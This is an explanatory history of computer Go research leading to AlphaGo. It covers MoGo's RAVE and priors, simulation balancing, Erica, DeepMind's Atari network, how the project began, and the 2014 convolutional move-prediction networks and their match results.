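Here n is the number of simulations through the position, and k is the number at which both estimates have equal weight. With k = 1,000, β is almost 1 at the first simulation, 0.5 after 1,000 and about 0.18 after 10,000. If a move's RAVE estimate is 60% and its ordinary win rate is 40%, its combined value is 50% after 1,000 simulations and 44% after 10,000.

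The second change gave each new move in the tree a prior. The move started with RLGO's estimate of its value, which the search treated as the result of a certain number of simulations already played. Fifty simulations worked best. If RLGO values a move at 0.70, the move starts with a record of 35 wins from 50. A loss in the first real simulation lowers its value only to 35/51, or 0.69. After 1,000 real simulations with 500 wins, the value is 535/1,050, or 0.51, and the prior hardly matters. A wrong prior wastes some search time but doesn't determine the final result.

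Gelly and Silver tested each step on a 9 by 9 board against GnuGo, with 3,000 simulations per move and several thousand games per version.

| Version of the search | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|
| UCT with random rollouts | 2% |
| UCT with MoGo's handwritten rollout rules | 24% |
| The same, with RAVE | 60% |
| The same, with RAVE and RLGO's value function as a prior | 69% |

RAVE made the largest difference. The prior added nine points, well outside the margin of error. The learned function worked better as a prior than one based on MoGo's handwritten rules. This was direct evidence that a value function too weak to win games by itself could improve a search.

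But the learned function was not used in the program that became famous. Silver notes that the 2007 release of MoGo used RAVE and an improved handwritten prior, without RLGO. MoGo's wins that year therefore show what RAVE and priors could do, but they aren't evidence that learning had overtaken handwritten knowledge. Silver also gives Gelly most of the credit for making the methods work in practice.

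### Balanced rollouts and Erica

Gelly and Silver also tried using RLGO's value function to choose moves in the rollouts, but the search played worse than it did with MoGo's simple rollout rules. On their own, policies based on the value function won more than 90% of games against MoGo's rules. But in a separate test against GnuGo at its weakest setting, with 5,000 simulations per move, the search won 49% of games with MoGo's rules and only 9% with the best RLGO policy, the same as with completely random rollouts.

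Gelly and Silver suspected that this happened because the learned policies skewed the average result, even though their individual moves were better. Speed wasn't the cause, because each version had the same number of simulations. In a timed game, RLGO would have done even worse, because its rollouts were about 29 times slower.

Silver and Tesauro, who wrote TD-Gammon, turned this suspicion into a training method in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing* (2009). They trained the rollout policy to make the average result accurate, rather than to play well. The method needs a set of positions with trustworthy values, for example from a long search by a strong program. The computer plays rollouts from each position and compares their average result with the trusted value. If the trusted value gives Black an 80% chance of winning but Black wins only 60% of the rollouts, training makes the moves in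 the rollouts that Black won more likely, for both players. If Black wins 90% of the rollouts, training makes those moves less likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would always reinforce the winner's moves, whereas simulation balancing allows a policy to make many mistakes, provided that Black's and White's mistakes cancel out. According to Silver, whose thesis includes the work, the balanced policies were more than 200 rating points stronger when used in a search than policies trained by supervised or ordinary reinforcement learning. All the policies used the same patterns and training data. But the boards were only 5 by 5 and 6 by 6, far smaller than the standard 19 by 19.

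Aja Huang, a doctoral student at National Taiwan Normal University and a 6-dan amateur, made simulation balancing work in a competitive program. The Chess Programming Wiki page *Shih-Chieh Huang*, which uses Huang's formal name, lists Coulom as the supervisor. Huang's program Erica had originally learned its rollout patterns by Coulom's 2007 method. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* (2010), Huang, Coulom and Shun-Shii Lin retrained those patterns by simulation balancing on a 9 by 9 board. They had Erica evaluate the training positions itself with long searches, so they no longer needed a stronger program. Erica's win rate against Fuego, the open-source program from Alberta, rose from 69% to 78%.

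The same year, Erica won the gold medal for full-board Go at the Computer Olympiad, ahead of Zen and Many Faces. It is hard to know how much simulation balancing contributed, because the published gain was on the small board and the American Go Association also names time management, or how the program divides its thinking time among moves, as one of Erica's major improvements.

Huang had used one of Silver's methods in a champion program before the two worked together at DeepMind. Huang finished a thesis on Monte Carlo tree search in Go in 2011 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at Alberta, where Silver had completed a doctorate two years earlier. There Huang worked on Erica and Fuego with Martin Müller, who had been one of Silver's examiners and had co-written Silver's papers on RLGO.

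### Deep reinforcement learning on Atari games

None of this work used deep networks. Reinforcement learning in Go had relied on small networks or sums of patterns. Researchers had reason to be careful about larger networks because in temporal-difference learning a network learns from its own predictions, so an error in one can carry into the next, and training may never converge.

DeepMind showed a way round this with video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. The network took in the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each possible action of the joystick and button, it estimated the total future score if the player took that action now, with points in the distant future counting for less. The program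 nearly always took the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally took a random one to explore.

The training rule was related to the temporal-difference update. After each action, the program added the points it had just won to a slightly discounted version of its highest prediction for the next screen, then moved its earlier prediction towards that sum. For example, the program might predict 9 points for an action, then score 1 point and expect 10 more. With a discount of 0.99, the target would be 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so training would raise the earlier prediction from 9 towards 10.9.

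To keep the training stable, the program stored its experiences and learned from random samples of them. Successive screens are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overfit what is happening at the moment. In a second paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues also calculated the targets with an older copy of the network. They updated this copy only occasionally, so the targets no longer shifted with every correction.

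The 2013 network beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. The 2015 version used the same design and settings for 49 games, though it trained a separate network for each. On 29 of them it scored at least three quarters as much as a professional games tester. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall. RLGO had needed a list of patterns, and NeuroGo a good deal of handwritten analysis, but this network learned its own features from the pixels and the score, without being given information about which objects on the screen mattered.

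The network did not look ahead, however. It turned the current screens into an action in one pass, and accounted for what might happen next only through predictions learned from past experience. This was enough for games of quick reactions, but the network scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must carry out a long series of steps before earning any points. In Go, the reward comes only at the end of the game, and an opponent looks for the one reply that refutes a move.

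Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, ran the search method UCT inside an emulator, a program that imitates the console and can try out actions in advance. UCT scored much higher than DeepMind's 2013 network on most of the same seven Atari games, but it was far too slow to play in real time, so they trained a convolutional network to imitate its choices. Search is easier to use in Go, because the rules alone determine the position after any move and a player has minutes to think rather than a fraction of a second.

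## Who started the project, when, and what did they want to know?

David Silver, who had worked on both DeepMind's Atari network and Go programs based on tree search, wanted to know how well a deep network could evaluate a Go position without searching ahead. He worked on this question with Aja Huang, who wrote the Go program Erica, and Chris Maddison, an intern. Ilya Sutskever of Google Brain, another AI research group within Google, had reached much the same idea by a different route. Accounts of where and when the work began don't fully agree.

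### The research question

Silver explained the question in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, a Communications of the ACM interview about the computing prize he won for his game-playing programs. He was keen to return to Go when he arrived at DeepMind because deep learning looked so promising. "So we started with a research question," he said, which was whether deep learning could handle both parts of position evaluation, predicting the winner and picking out a good move.

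On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained why the question seemed natural at the time. Deep learning had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and he thought that if it could scale up well enough to classify photographs, it might also scale up well enough to handle the black and white stones on a Go board.

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs, and researchers competed each year to build the program that best recognised what was in them. The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a convolutional network. Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Geoffrey Hinton, had trained it on graphics processors (GPUs), which are designed for video games but are also fast at the matrix arithmetic that neural networks need. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, a history for the Computer History Museum, attributes the sudden success of deep learning to GPUs and to the large sets of labelled data that the internet had made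 available. Maddison and colleagues give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3%, counting an error when the right label wasn't among the network's five best guesses. By 2014 a deeper network had reduced this to 7.0%.

ImageNet gave Silver a good reason to try deep learning on Go, but not much evidence of how well it would work, because a small change can matter far more in a Go position than in a photograph. One extra stone can kill a string of thirty, while a picture of a cat still shows a cat if you change one pixel.

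Predicting the winner is also harder to learn from game records than picking a move. Maddison and colleagues collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between people. Each position was paired with the move the player chose, but all the positions in a game share a single result, so there were only 160,000 results to learn from. This may be partly why their paper deals only with moves. The team answered the other half of Silver's question later, with the value network. In his Strachey Lecture at Oxford in February 2016, Hassabis called that network the core of the breakthrough. The team trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

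Silver told the podcast that the project was "really a scientific investigation". That fairly describes the question, but the group also had a more practical aim. Maddison and colleagues wrote in December 2014 that the "overarching goal" was to build a strong Go program. They already had good results by then, so the goal may have grown. Silver's account to Communications of the ACM suggests that he saw the first experiment as a test of whether to go further. He felt that if networks could reach amateur dan level by choosing each move from the position alone, it would be time to speed up the project.

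DeepMind had wider reasons for being interested in Go. Hassabis said at Oxford that they took it on because it combines pattern recognition with planning, and the Atari network had done little planning. He also wanted programs that learned for themselves. As a student he had followed Deep Blue's match against Kasparov, and noticed that the machine couldn't even have played noughts and crosses unless someone reprogrammed it from scratch. Success at Go would also attract attention. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, an interview for *The Verge*, he told Byford that Go had always been "a holy grail for AI research". He said all this in early 2016, when he knew that AlphaGo worked, so his account may be tidier than the original reasoning.

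### Why the first network copied people

The first network that Silver and his colleagues trained for AlphaGo only mimicked the moves in human games, which was an odd choice for Silver. He had gone to Alberta because he believed that a program should learn by trial and error, and he says he already felt then that no system could get beyond human level just by mimicking people.

He later called the human games an expedient. They let the group study deep learning by itself before turning to reinforcement learning. This was a sensible order, because a program that learns from self-play can fail for at least two reasons. The network may be unable to represent what a good player knows, or training may never find the right weights. Silver had already met this difficulty with RLGO. The program was weak, and it was hard to tell how much of the weakness came from its simple patterns and how much from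 reinforcement learning.

Supervised learning removes most of this confusion, because the training examples don't depend on how well the network plays. Researchers can also measure progress on games the network hasn't seen. If a large network trained on millions of examples had still predicted only about 35% of moves, like the earlier systems, Silver would have had good evidence that deep networks were not the answer.

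The drawback is that the network learns whatever is in the records. I-Chen Wu, a professor in Taiwan who works on game-playing programs, described one consequence in a 2017 talk, which 林 (2017) reported in Chinese. Strong players stop a local fight as soon as both can see which stones are dead, so their games seldom contain the sequences that kill a string. A network trained on those games therefore has trouble learning about life and death. Wu advised against assuming that the strongest players' games make the best training data.

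When Silver and Hassabis announced AlphaGo in January 2016, they wrote that their goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them", and that the program had moved on from imitation to learning from games against itself.

### Sutskever's half-second argument

Maddison remembers a different starting point. He was a master's student in Toronto when Sutskever got in touch and argued that they should work on Go. Maddison described the argument to *New Scientist* in an interview that TrustMeBro's *How an intern helped build the AI that shook the world* (2026) summarises. It runs roughly like this:

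1. An expert can look at a Go board and choose a very good move in half a second.
2. Half a second is about as long as the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, needs to process an image once from start to finish.
3. ImageNet had shown that neural networks are good at approximating what the visual cortex does in a single pass.
4. A neural network should therefore be able to learn a fairly good policy for Go.

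Maddison was persuaded, and joined Google Brain as an intern in the summer of 2014.

Sutskever saw good players' reliance on intuition as a reason for optimism, though researchers had often said it made Go hard for computers. Brain cells are slow and can't do many steps one after another in half a second, so he took the speed of that intuition as a sign that the calculation behind it must be short. By this argument, Go would have looked harder for computers if good players had needed a long chain of conscious reasoning.

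It isn't clear how much an expert sees in half a second. Hassabis noted in his lecture that great Go players often say a move "felt right", whereas great chess players can tell you exactly how they worked it out. This suggests that Go players can't always explain their moves, but not that they find them quickly. The closest thing to a test is in the first paper, where Huang, a 6-dan amateur, tried to predict the moves in a sample of positions and got 52% right, about the same as the network. But Maddison and colleagues don't mention a time limit, and Huang may have spent much longer than half a second on each position.

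In a real game, a player who replies instantly may have been studying that part of the board for the past hour, so a quick move can draw on earlier, slower thinking. A fairer test would show experts unfamiliar positions for half a second each and then cover the board.

The timing in the second step is also loose. Neuroscientists usually estimate that the first pass through the visual cortex takes between a tenth and a fifth of a second. Half a second would leave time for signals to travel back to earlier areas, so the brain could revise its first impression. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because a network with more layers can imitate several passes. Matching the expert's glance may just need a deeper network than matching a single pass would.

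The step from photographs to Go is riskier. Even if a network with the right weights exists, training has to find them. Silver drew this distinction on the podcast, saying that researchers already knew neural networks could represent any function, and that the surprise was how well large ones learn. Many had expected training to get stuck at a mediocre set of weights. ImageNet was strong evidence that this needn't happen with photographs, for which there were plenty of labelled examples. But Go, with its abrupt changes from one position to the next, might still need far more examples than people had ever recorded, and only an experiment could settle whether it did.

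Even if every step of Sutskever's argument was right, it gave no reason to expect that a network alone would beat a professional. A network that matches the moves an expert would choose at first glance should lose to the same expert with time to think, and professionals often think for hours.

The first network's mistakes fit this account fairly well. Maddison and colleagues found that the network sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether large groups of stones were alive. Wu's point about unfinished fights may also partly explain these mistakes. A human player would normally stop and work out whether the groups were alive, and tree search was already good at such whole-board judgements. Maddison and colleagues concluded that networks and search were probably complementary.

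The argument is also only about choosing a move, and Silver wanted to know about predicting the winner as well. One could make a similar case for that, because experts can tell roughly who is ahead at a glance. But in a close game they count the territory carefully, which takes much longer than half a second.

### How the researchers came to Go

Silver and Hassabis met through junior chess when they were both 15. Silver played in Suffolk, where he said Hassabis would turn up from London, win the local tournament and take the £50 prize as pocket money (Whipple, 2018, *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, a profile of Hassabis in *The Times Magazine*). Both later studied computer science at Cambridge.

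Hassabis had started chess at four and was second in the world for his age at 12, but gave up competing at the top level soon afterwards. At 16 he was working on the computer game *Theme Park*, including a simple form of AI that made the game respond to how people played. The game sold 15 million copies. He told Whipple that from then on he always had a company like DeepMind in mind and chose his later jobs and studies accordingly.

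After Cambridge they worked together at Elixir Studios, a games company in London, with Hassabis in charge and Silver as lead programmer. According to millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, they set out to make the most sophisticated video game in history. The game, *Republic: The Revolution*, was to have hundreds of characters, each with its own personality, but no home computer of the time could run it as planned. Silver spent sleepless nights preparing demonstrations, which the team ran on special machines with several processors. Elixir eventually released a reduced version.

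Silver spent five years in the games industry and came to think that its AI consisted of "short term fixes". While taking a year off to decide what to do next, he read the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. He wrote to Sutton, asking him to supervise a doctorate in computer Go. Sutton was seriously ill with cancer and replied that he would be happy to do it if he was still alive. Sutton recovered, and Silver joined him at the University of Alberta, which also had one of the world's strongest games research groups.

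Go attracted Silver partly because, as he said on the podcast, he would never become a grandmaster however many hours he gave it, but he might understand how to build something that played better than he did. His accounts of when he first learned the game differ. On the podcast he says he discovered it at university, but he told Communications of the ACM that he learned it as a young child, didn't pursue it, and took it up again after moving to London, at a club in the crypt of a church in Hampstead. The difference doesn't matter much for AlphaGo, but it is a reason to be cautious about dates from interviews given years later.

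After closing Elixir, Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London because he wanted ideas from outside computer science. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Silver began advising the company that year. He held a research post and then a lectureship at University College London, and joined DeepMind full-time in 2013.

Taiwan Today's *Taiwan genius helps computer trounce human Go champ* (2016) says Huang had already been at DeepMind since 2012. He told a conference in the Netherlands in June 2016 that his path there began with a love of the game. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) reports that his first program, AjaGo, entered the Computer Olympiad about ten years earlier and didn't get far, which made him want to write a much stronger one. Lin Shun-shii, who supervised his thesis in Taiwan,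 told Taiwan Today that Huang then spent 10 to 16 hours a day on Erica for nearly a decade. So when the project began, DeepMind had a strong player who had also written a champion program, though that program didn't use deep learning.

Sutskever and Maddison connected the project to Toronto, where much of the recent progress in deep learning had come from. Sutskever had studied there and co-invented AlexNet. He had worked with Vinod Nair on predicting Go moves in 2008, four years before ImageNet made convolutional networks popular. Maddison later became a doctoral student of Hinton's. He told Haikara (2016), in *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, an article for the University of Toronto, that he wasn't a particularly strong Go player and that the technology meant he didn't need to be.

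### What Google's purchase made possible

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, according to the London Review of Books (2016), and Whipple gives the price as £400 million. Hassabis said at Oxford that DeepMind had joined Google to "accelerate our mission". He also told Whipple that he didn't want a life of earnings calls and quarterly targets, which he might have faced if DeepMind had stayed independent and become a public company. Google didn't expect a quick profit from DeepMind, so he could concentrate on research. Those terms made it easier to justify a project on a board game with no product in sight.

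The purchase also put Silver and Huang in the same company as Sutskever. All three have google.com addresses on the first paper, and only Maddison has a University of Toronto address. Sharing code, machines and interns is much simpler within one company than between two.

The most concrete benefit was computing power. Maddison and colleagues trained 50 copies of their network at once, each on its own GPU, using a method that Google researchers had published in 2012. Each copy worked through different positions and sent its corrections to a shared set of weights without waiting for the others. This sped up training a great deal, although some corrections were slightly out of date when they arrived. The group then finished training on a single GPU.

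Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh independently trained a smaller network on human games in the same year. It predicted 44% of moves, compared with 55% for the larger one, but the smaller network was still a clear improvement on the older pattern systems. A university group could therefore have found out that deep learning worked in Go with far fewer resources and without Google's help.

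Google's hardware mattered more later. In the talk that 林 reported, Wu said that a laboratory with only one GPU would need 28 years to produce AlphaGo's value network. That figure probably includes generating the 30 million games of self-play, because training the network took about a week on 50 GPUs, or roughly a year on one. Wu also credited AlphaGo's methods and the many deep-learning scientists on the team, but he thought computing power was decisive and that whoever had more GPUs would win. Huang was more restrained at Leiden, saying that being part of Google had helped and attributing the program's strength to its neural networks.

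### Conflicting dates and places

In Hurley's *IT Brew* article *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, Google says that Silver and Huang began the project in 2013 and that Maddison, whom Sutskever was advising, joined in 2014. But Silver says in the same article that the team spent about two years on AlphaGo before the match with Lee Sedol, which would put the start in early 2014. Maddison similarly told Haikara in February 2016 that it had been a small-scale project two years earlier. According to the Wikipedia article *Aja Huang*, Huang joined DeepMind in 2012 but the AlphaGo project only in 2014.

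These dates may refer to different things. Silver says he wanted to return to Go when he arrived at DeepMind, and he became a full-time employee in 2013, so he and Huang may well have discussed it or tried a few things that year. The evidence for experiments is from 2014. Maddison's internship began that summer, and the paper with him as first author came out in December. It seems most likely that Silver and Huang took an interest in 2013 and that the work on deep networks got going in 2014, but dating the first experiment with confidence would require records from inside the company.

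If the project began in 2013, DeepMind was still an independent start-up, but if it began with Maddison, Google had already owned the company for several months. Silver mixed the two periods when he told the podcast that AlphaGo was born at "a startup company known as DeepMind" and named Maddison as one of the three people involved.

Accounts also differ on where Maddison was an intern. According to TrustMeBro, he joined Google Brain in the summer of 2014. Haikara, writing in February 2016, says Maddison took leave "last year" to be an intern at DeepMind in London. The simplest explanation is that he interned at Google Brain in 2014 and then at DeepMind in 2015. This fits the papers, since the first lists him under the University of Toronto and the *Nature* paper of January 2016 lists him under DeepMind.

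Silver and Maddison each describe the start as they saw it, and they differ on whose idea it was. On the podcast, Silver named Huang and Maddison but not Sutskever, and traced the idea to ImageNet and his own long interest in Go. Maddison says Sutskever had the idea and recruited him. Both accounts are believable, because Silver had written a doctoral thesis on evaluating Go positions and Sutskever had published a Go network in 2008.

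The paper supports a shared origin, since two of its authors were at DeepMind, one at Google Brain and one at Toronto. Google's version, in which Maddison joined Silver and Huang while Sutskever was advising him, is also compatible with that. Quite possibly, the two groups had the idea separately and began working together once they were in the same company. Clark and Storkey reached it independently in Edinburgh, and after 2012 it was a fairly obvious experiment for anyone who knew about both Go programs and image recognition.

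## What did the first experiment show?

The first experiment showed that a deep network could choose good Go moves without searching ahead. The network that Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver trained in 2014 beat a traditional Go program in almost every game and was competitive with a modest tree search.

Huang sent the draft by Maddison and colleagues to the mailing list for Go programmers on 19 December 2014, and he and Silver answered questions there. Their answers included several details that aren't in the paper. The questions also led the group to play extra matches, which Maddison and colleagues included in the version they published at a machine-learning conference in 2015.

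### The games and the input

The games came from the KGS server. In their abstract, Maddison and colleagues call these professional games, but they later say the players varied in rank, with more games from the lower dan grades than from the higher ones. They set aside 2 million of the 29.4 million positions for testing before shuffling the positions, which kept the test games separate from the training games. Otherwise the network could have scored well by remembering training positions only a move or two away from those in the test.

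A program first converted each position into 36 grids of 19 by 19 points, called planes. Each plane had a 1 at every point that met a particular condition and a 0 at every other point.

| Information about each point | Planes |
|---|---|
| Black stone, white stone or empty | 3 |
| Number of liberties (1, 2, 3, or 4 and more) | 4 |
| Number of liberties after a move here | 6 |
| Whether a move here is legal | 1 |
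| How many turns ago a player moved here | 5 |
| How many stones a move here would capture | 7 |
| Whether a move here captures a string in a ladder | 1 |
| Rank of the player to move | 9 |

A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly reduces a string to a single liberty, and each attempt to escape only makes the string longer. The stones zigzag across the board until the string either reaches the edge and is captured or reaches a friendly stone and escapes. To fill in the ladder plane, a program has to work out how the chase will end.

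Maddison and colleagues trained the network on all the games and used the rank planes to input the rank of the player making each move. If a 5-dan player made the move, they filled the fifth rank plane with 1s and the other eight with 0s. Without the rank planes, the network would mostly have imitated weaker players, who had played more of the games. Training only on the strongest players' games would have thrown away most of the examples.

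The researchers normally set the network's rank to 9 dan when it played. To check that this helped, they had it play a slightly smaller network trained without ranks. The first network won 49% of games when set to 1 dan, 60% at 5 dan and 68% at 9 dan. It could thus learn from weaker players' games without having to play like them.

### The network

The best network had 12 layers with 128 filters in each. The filters covered 5 by 5 points in the first layer and 3 by 3 in the later ones. Each later layer combined neighbouring results from the layer before it, which extended the network's reach by one point. The output for each point could therefore depend on stones up to 14 points away in each direction, enough to cover the whole board for a move at the centre. A three-layer network with the same design would reach only five points.

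On the mailing list, a reader of Maddison and colleagues couldn't reproduce their figure of 2.3 million weights, so Huang set out the sum:

- First layer: 5 × 5 × 36 × 128 = 115,200
- The other 11 layers: 11 × 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 1,622,016
- Output: 3 × 3 × 128 × 2 = 2,304
- Biases: 12 × 128 × 361 + 2 × 361 = 555,218

The total is 2,294,738, more than 200 times as many weights as Sutskever and Nair's network had in 2008. The biases are constants that the network adds to each filter's result. They differ from point to point, so the network can treat the edge of the board differently from the centre. It applies all the other weights at each of the 361 points, which makes about 630 million connections. (The "several billion" in the paper's introduction doesn't fit this design.)

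The output is a score for each point on the board, with one set of scores for when Black is to move and another for White. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If move i has the score xᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(x₃₆₁))

If there were only three possible moves, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 71%, 26% and 4%. During a game, the network played the move with the highest probability.

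The 50 copies trained in parallel each made 25 passes through the data. One GPU then made three more passes with smaller and smaller corrections. After training, a 10-layer version predicted 55% of moves in the training games and 54.5% in the test games, so it had memorised very little. Maddison and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger network would do better.

The cost of all this outside Google is hard to estimate. Hugh Perkins, a programmer who read the draft by Maddison and colleagues, put it at about $2,000 on rented GPUs, although the factors he listed multiply to about $1,300. He also assumed 25 passes in total, and the cost would have been far higher if each of the 50 copies made 25 full passes.

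### Predicting human moves

The 12-layer network predicted 55.2% of the moves in the test games, so the 34 to 35% that earlier methods had reached was not a natural limit.

Erik van der Werf, who had trained a small network to predict moves years earlier, called the result so impressive that it seemed "a bit suspicious". He asked whether Go could really be that simple, or whether players mostly repeat the same patterns. He also wanted a test on professional games more recent than any in the training data, which the group didn't provide.

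Huang's score of 52% is much less precise than the network's, with a margin of plus or minus 5.8 points. If that margin is a standard error, like the others in the paper, he looked at only about 75 positions, and his true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 64%. Silver added on the mailing list that Huang had been tired at the time, and invited other players to try 200 random positions. The result is good evidence that the network scored in the same range as a strong amateur, but not that it was better.

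For a tree search, the network's second and third choices matter too. Maddison and colleagues found that the human's move was among the network's ten most probable moves in 94% of positions. A search that considered only ten moves at each turn would have 10,000 four-move sequences to examine instead of about 3.9 billion, but it would miss the human's move in about one position in 17.

### Playing without search

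Because accurate predictions don't guarantee good play, Maddison and colleagues also tested networks of different sizes in games against GnuGo at its highest level.

| Network | Moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters each | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters each | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters each | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters each | 54.5% | 94.7% |
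| 12 layers, 128 filters each | 55.2% | 97.2% |

"Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" compares the smallest network with the largest to show the benefit of size and depth, but most of the improvement came from adding filters. With three layers, going from 16 filters to 128 raised the win rate from 3.4% to 61.8%. Depth also mattered, as adding nine more layers raised the win rate to 97.2%. The last few percentage points of accuracy made a large difference to the win rate, probably because a single bad move can lose a game.

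The matches against programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were a harder test.

| Opponent | Rollouts per move | Games won by the network |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo | 100,000 | 45.9% |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% |

According to the abstract, the network matched a state-of-the-art tree search that simulates two million positions per move. That search was Pachi with 10,000 rollouts per move, each about 200 moves long. With ten times as many rollouts, Pachi won 89% of the games. Fuego won most of its games against the network even with the shorter search, but those results are less certain because the margins of error suggest only about 30 games at each setting.

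It was still a remarkable result for a program that evaluated the board once per move. Maddison and colleagues printed one of its wins against Fuego at 100,000 rollouts and pointed out its good opening play, standard corner sequences and skilful ko fights, in which the players repeatedly recapture the same stones. Such wins were unusual, since the network lost about seven of every eight games at that setting.

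### Adding a tree search without slowing it down

The group then used the network to suggest moves to a Monte Carlo tree search, but the network was much slower than the search. The search could play about 47,000 rollouts per second on one machine, while the network took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, or about 850 positions per second. Smaller batches took almost as long, so a search that waited for the network at every new position would have evaluated only about seven positions per second.

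Their solution was to let the search carry on while the network worked:

1. The search adds new positions to its tree as usual and puts them in a queue.
2. When the queue holds 128 positions, the program sends them to the GPU together.
3. The search continues on the ordinary processor, without the network's advice on those positions.
4. When the results arrive, the program adds them to the tree as priors, and later simulations favour the moves that the network liked.

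Each result arrives after the search has played about 7,000 more rollouts. Maddison and colleagues acknowledged that a program that used each result immediately would have played significantly better if speed did not matter.

Other Go programmers already had ways of using advice that was slow to arrive. In the discussion of the paper by Maddison and colleagues, David Fotland said that his program, The Many Faces of Go, used its old handcrafted engine in a similar way. A position typically had 40 to 200 rollouts before the engine's advice arrived. Martin Müller, who had helped develop Fuego, said that many programs did something similar and that the new challenge was handling the GPU, which works best on many positions at once.

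With 10,000 rollouts per move, the combined program beat the bare network in 67.6% of games, and with 100,000 it won 86.7%. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, thought the first figure was low and asked whether the rollouts were weak. Huang agreed that they were still very simple, using only patterns of 3 by 3 points together with the RAVE method from MoGo.

These matches show that search improved the network, but measuring how much the network improved the search would require a match against the same search without the network. Mark Wagner, another programmer on the list, asked for this comparison. Huang thanked him for his suggestions but gave no figures, and Silver told the list that the team had permission to release only what was in the paper.

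The published results allow a rough estimate of the combined program's strength. It won 87% of its games against the bare network. Pachi, one of the best free programs, won 89% against the same network with the same number of rollouts. The two were therefore probably about equally strong, despite the combined program's crude rollouts, but there was no sign yet of a program that could challenge professionals.

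Go programmers disagreed about how much stronger the approach could make their programs. Yamashita thought the network combined with Erica's better rollouts could be a contender for the strongest program. Hideki Kato replied that priors helped only a little, and that programs would not reach the next level of strength until their rollouts judged more accurately which stones were alive.

### The smaller network from Edinburgh

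Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had released their own results a few days earlier. On 16 December, the American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) quoted a press report that "one of the last bastions of human mastery over computers" was about to fall. Clark and Storkey report in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) that their best network took about four days to train on a single GPU. They suggested that the obvious next step was to combine such a network with a tree search, which DeepMind's group had already done.

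| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 12 |
| Filters per layer | 32 to 64 | 128 |
| Training positions | 14.7 million | 27.4 million |
| Recent moves in the input | None | Last five |
| Player's rank in the input | No | Yes |
| KGS moves predicted | 44.4% | 55.2% |
| Wins against GnuGo | 86% | 97.2% |
| Wins against Fuego 1.1 at 10 seconds per move | 12% | 33% |

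The last row comes from extra matches Huang played after the draft came out. The group had first tested against a newer and stronger version of Fuego, which made the two networks look closer in strength than they were. DeepMind's network also faced Fuego on a faster processor, so the real gap was probably a little wider than these figures show.

Clark and Storkey left recent moves out of the input. Except in a ko, the best move depends only on the stones on the board, and they wanted to know whether a network could evaluate them without other clues. A network given the last move can often predict the next one just by choosing a nearby point. It may also learn to treat the last move as a good one, which is risky against weaker opponents. They noted that when Sutskever and Nair removed recent moves from one of their networks, its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8%.

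Huang hadn't measured the effect, but he thought recent moves were important because so much of Go is answering the opponent's last move. Silver guessed that with this input the Edinburgh network would already be close to 50%. Other programmers were divided. Stefan Kaitschick called the last move "a kind of self-delusion" because it adds almost no information about the position. Petr Baudis, who co-wrote Pachi, pointed out that people also rely on the last move when they work out a sequence.

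The two sets of results support Silver's guess. DeepMind's six-layer network won 84% of its games against GnuGo, about the same as the Edinburgh network, but it predicted 51% of moves rather than 44%. Its accuracy was therefore about seven points higher without any visible gain in strength, and recent moves are the most likely reason.

The mismatch between prediction accuracy and playing strength is even bigger among the smaller networks. A five-layer network from Edinburgh predicted only 37% of moves in professional games but won 71% of its games against GnuGo, while DeepMind's smallest network predicted 37.5% of KGS moves and won just 3.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because professional moves were harder to predict and the networks had different designs. But it shows that accuracy is a poor guide to strength when networks have different inputs.

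Recent moves can't explain why DeepMind's best network also played much better. It probably did so because it was larger and trained on more data, and perhaps because of the rank input, but neither group ran the experiments that would separate these causes.

The two groups also handled symmetry differently. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change the game, so a network's predictions should rotate or reflect with the board. Clark and Storkey built this symmetry into the weights, which raised the accuracy of their five-layer network from 35.0% to 36.8%. They calculated that training on all eight versions of every position instead would take almost a month. DeepMind's group had enough computing power to train on randomly rotated and reflected boards. The group also tried symmetric weights, which raised accuracy by one percentage point with three layers but made no improvement with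 six. With enough layers and computing power, the network could learn the symmetry from examples.

### The paper and later descriptions of it

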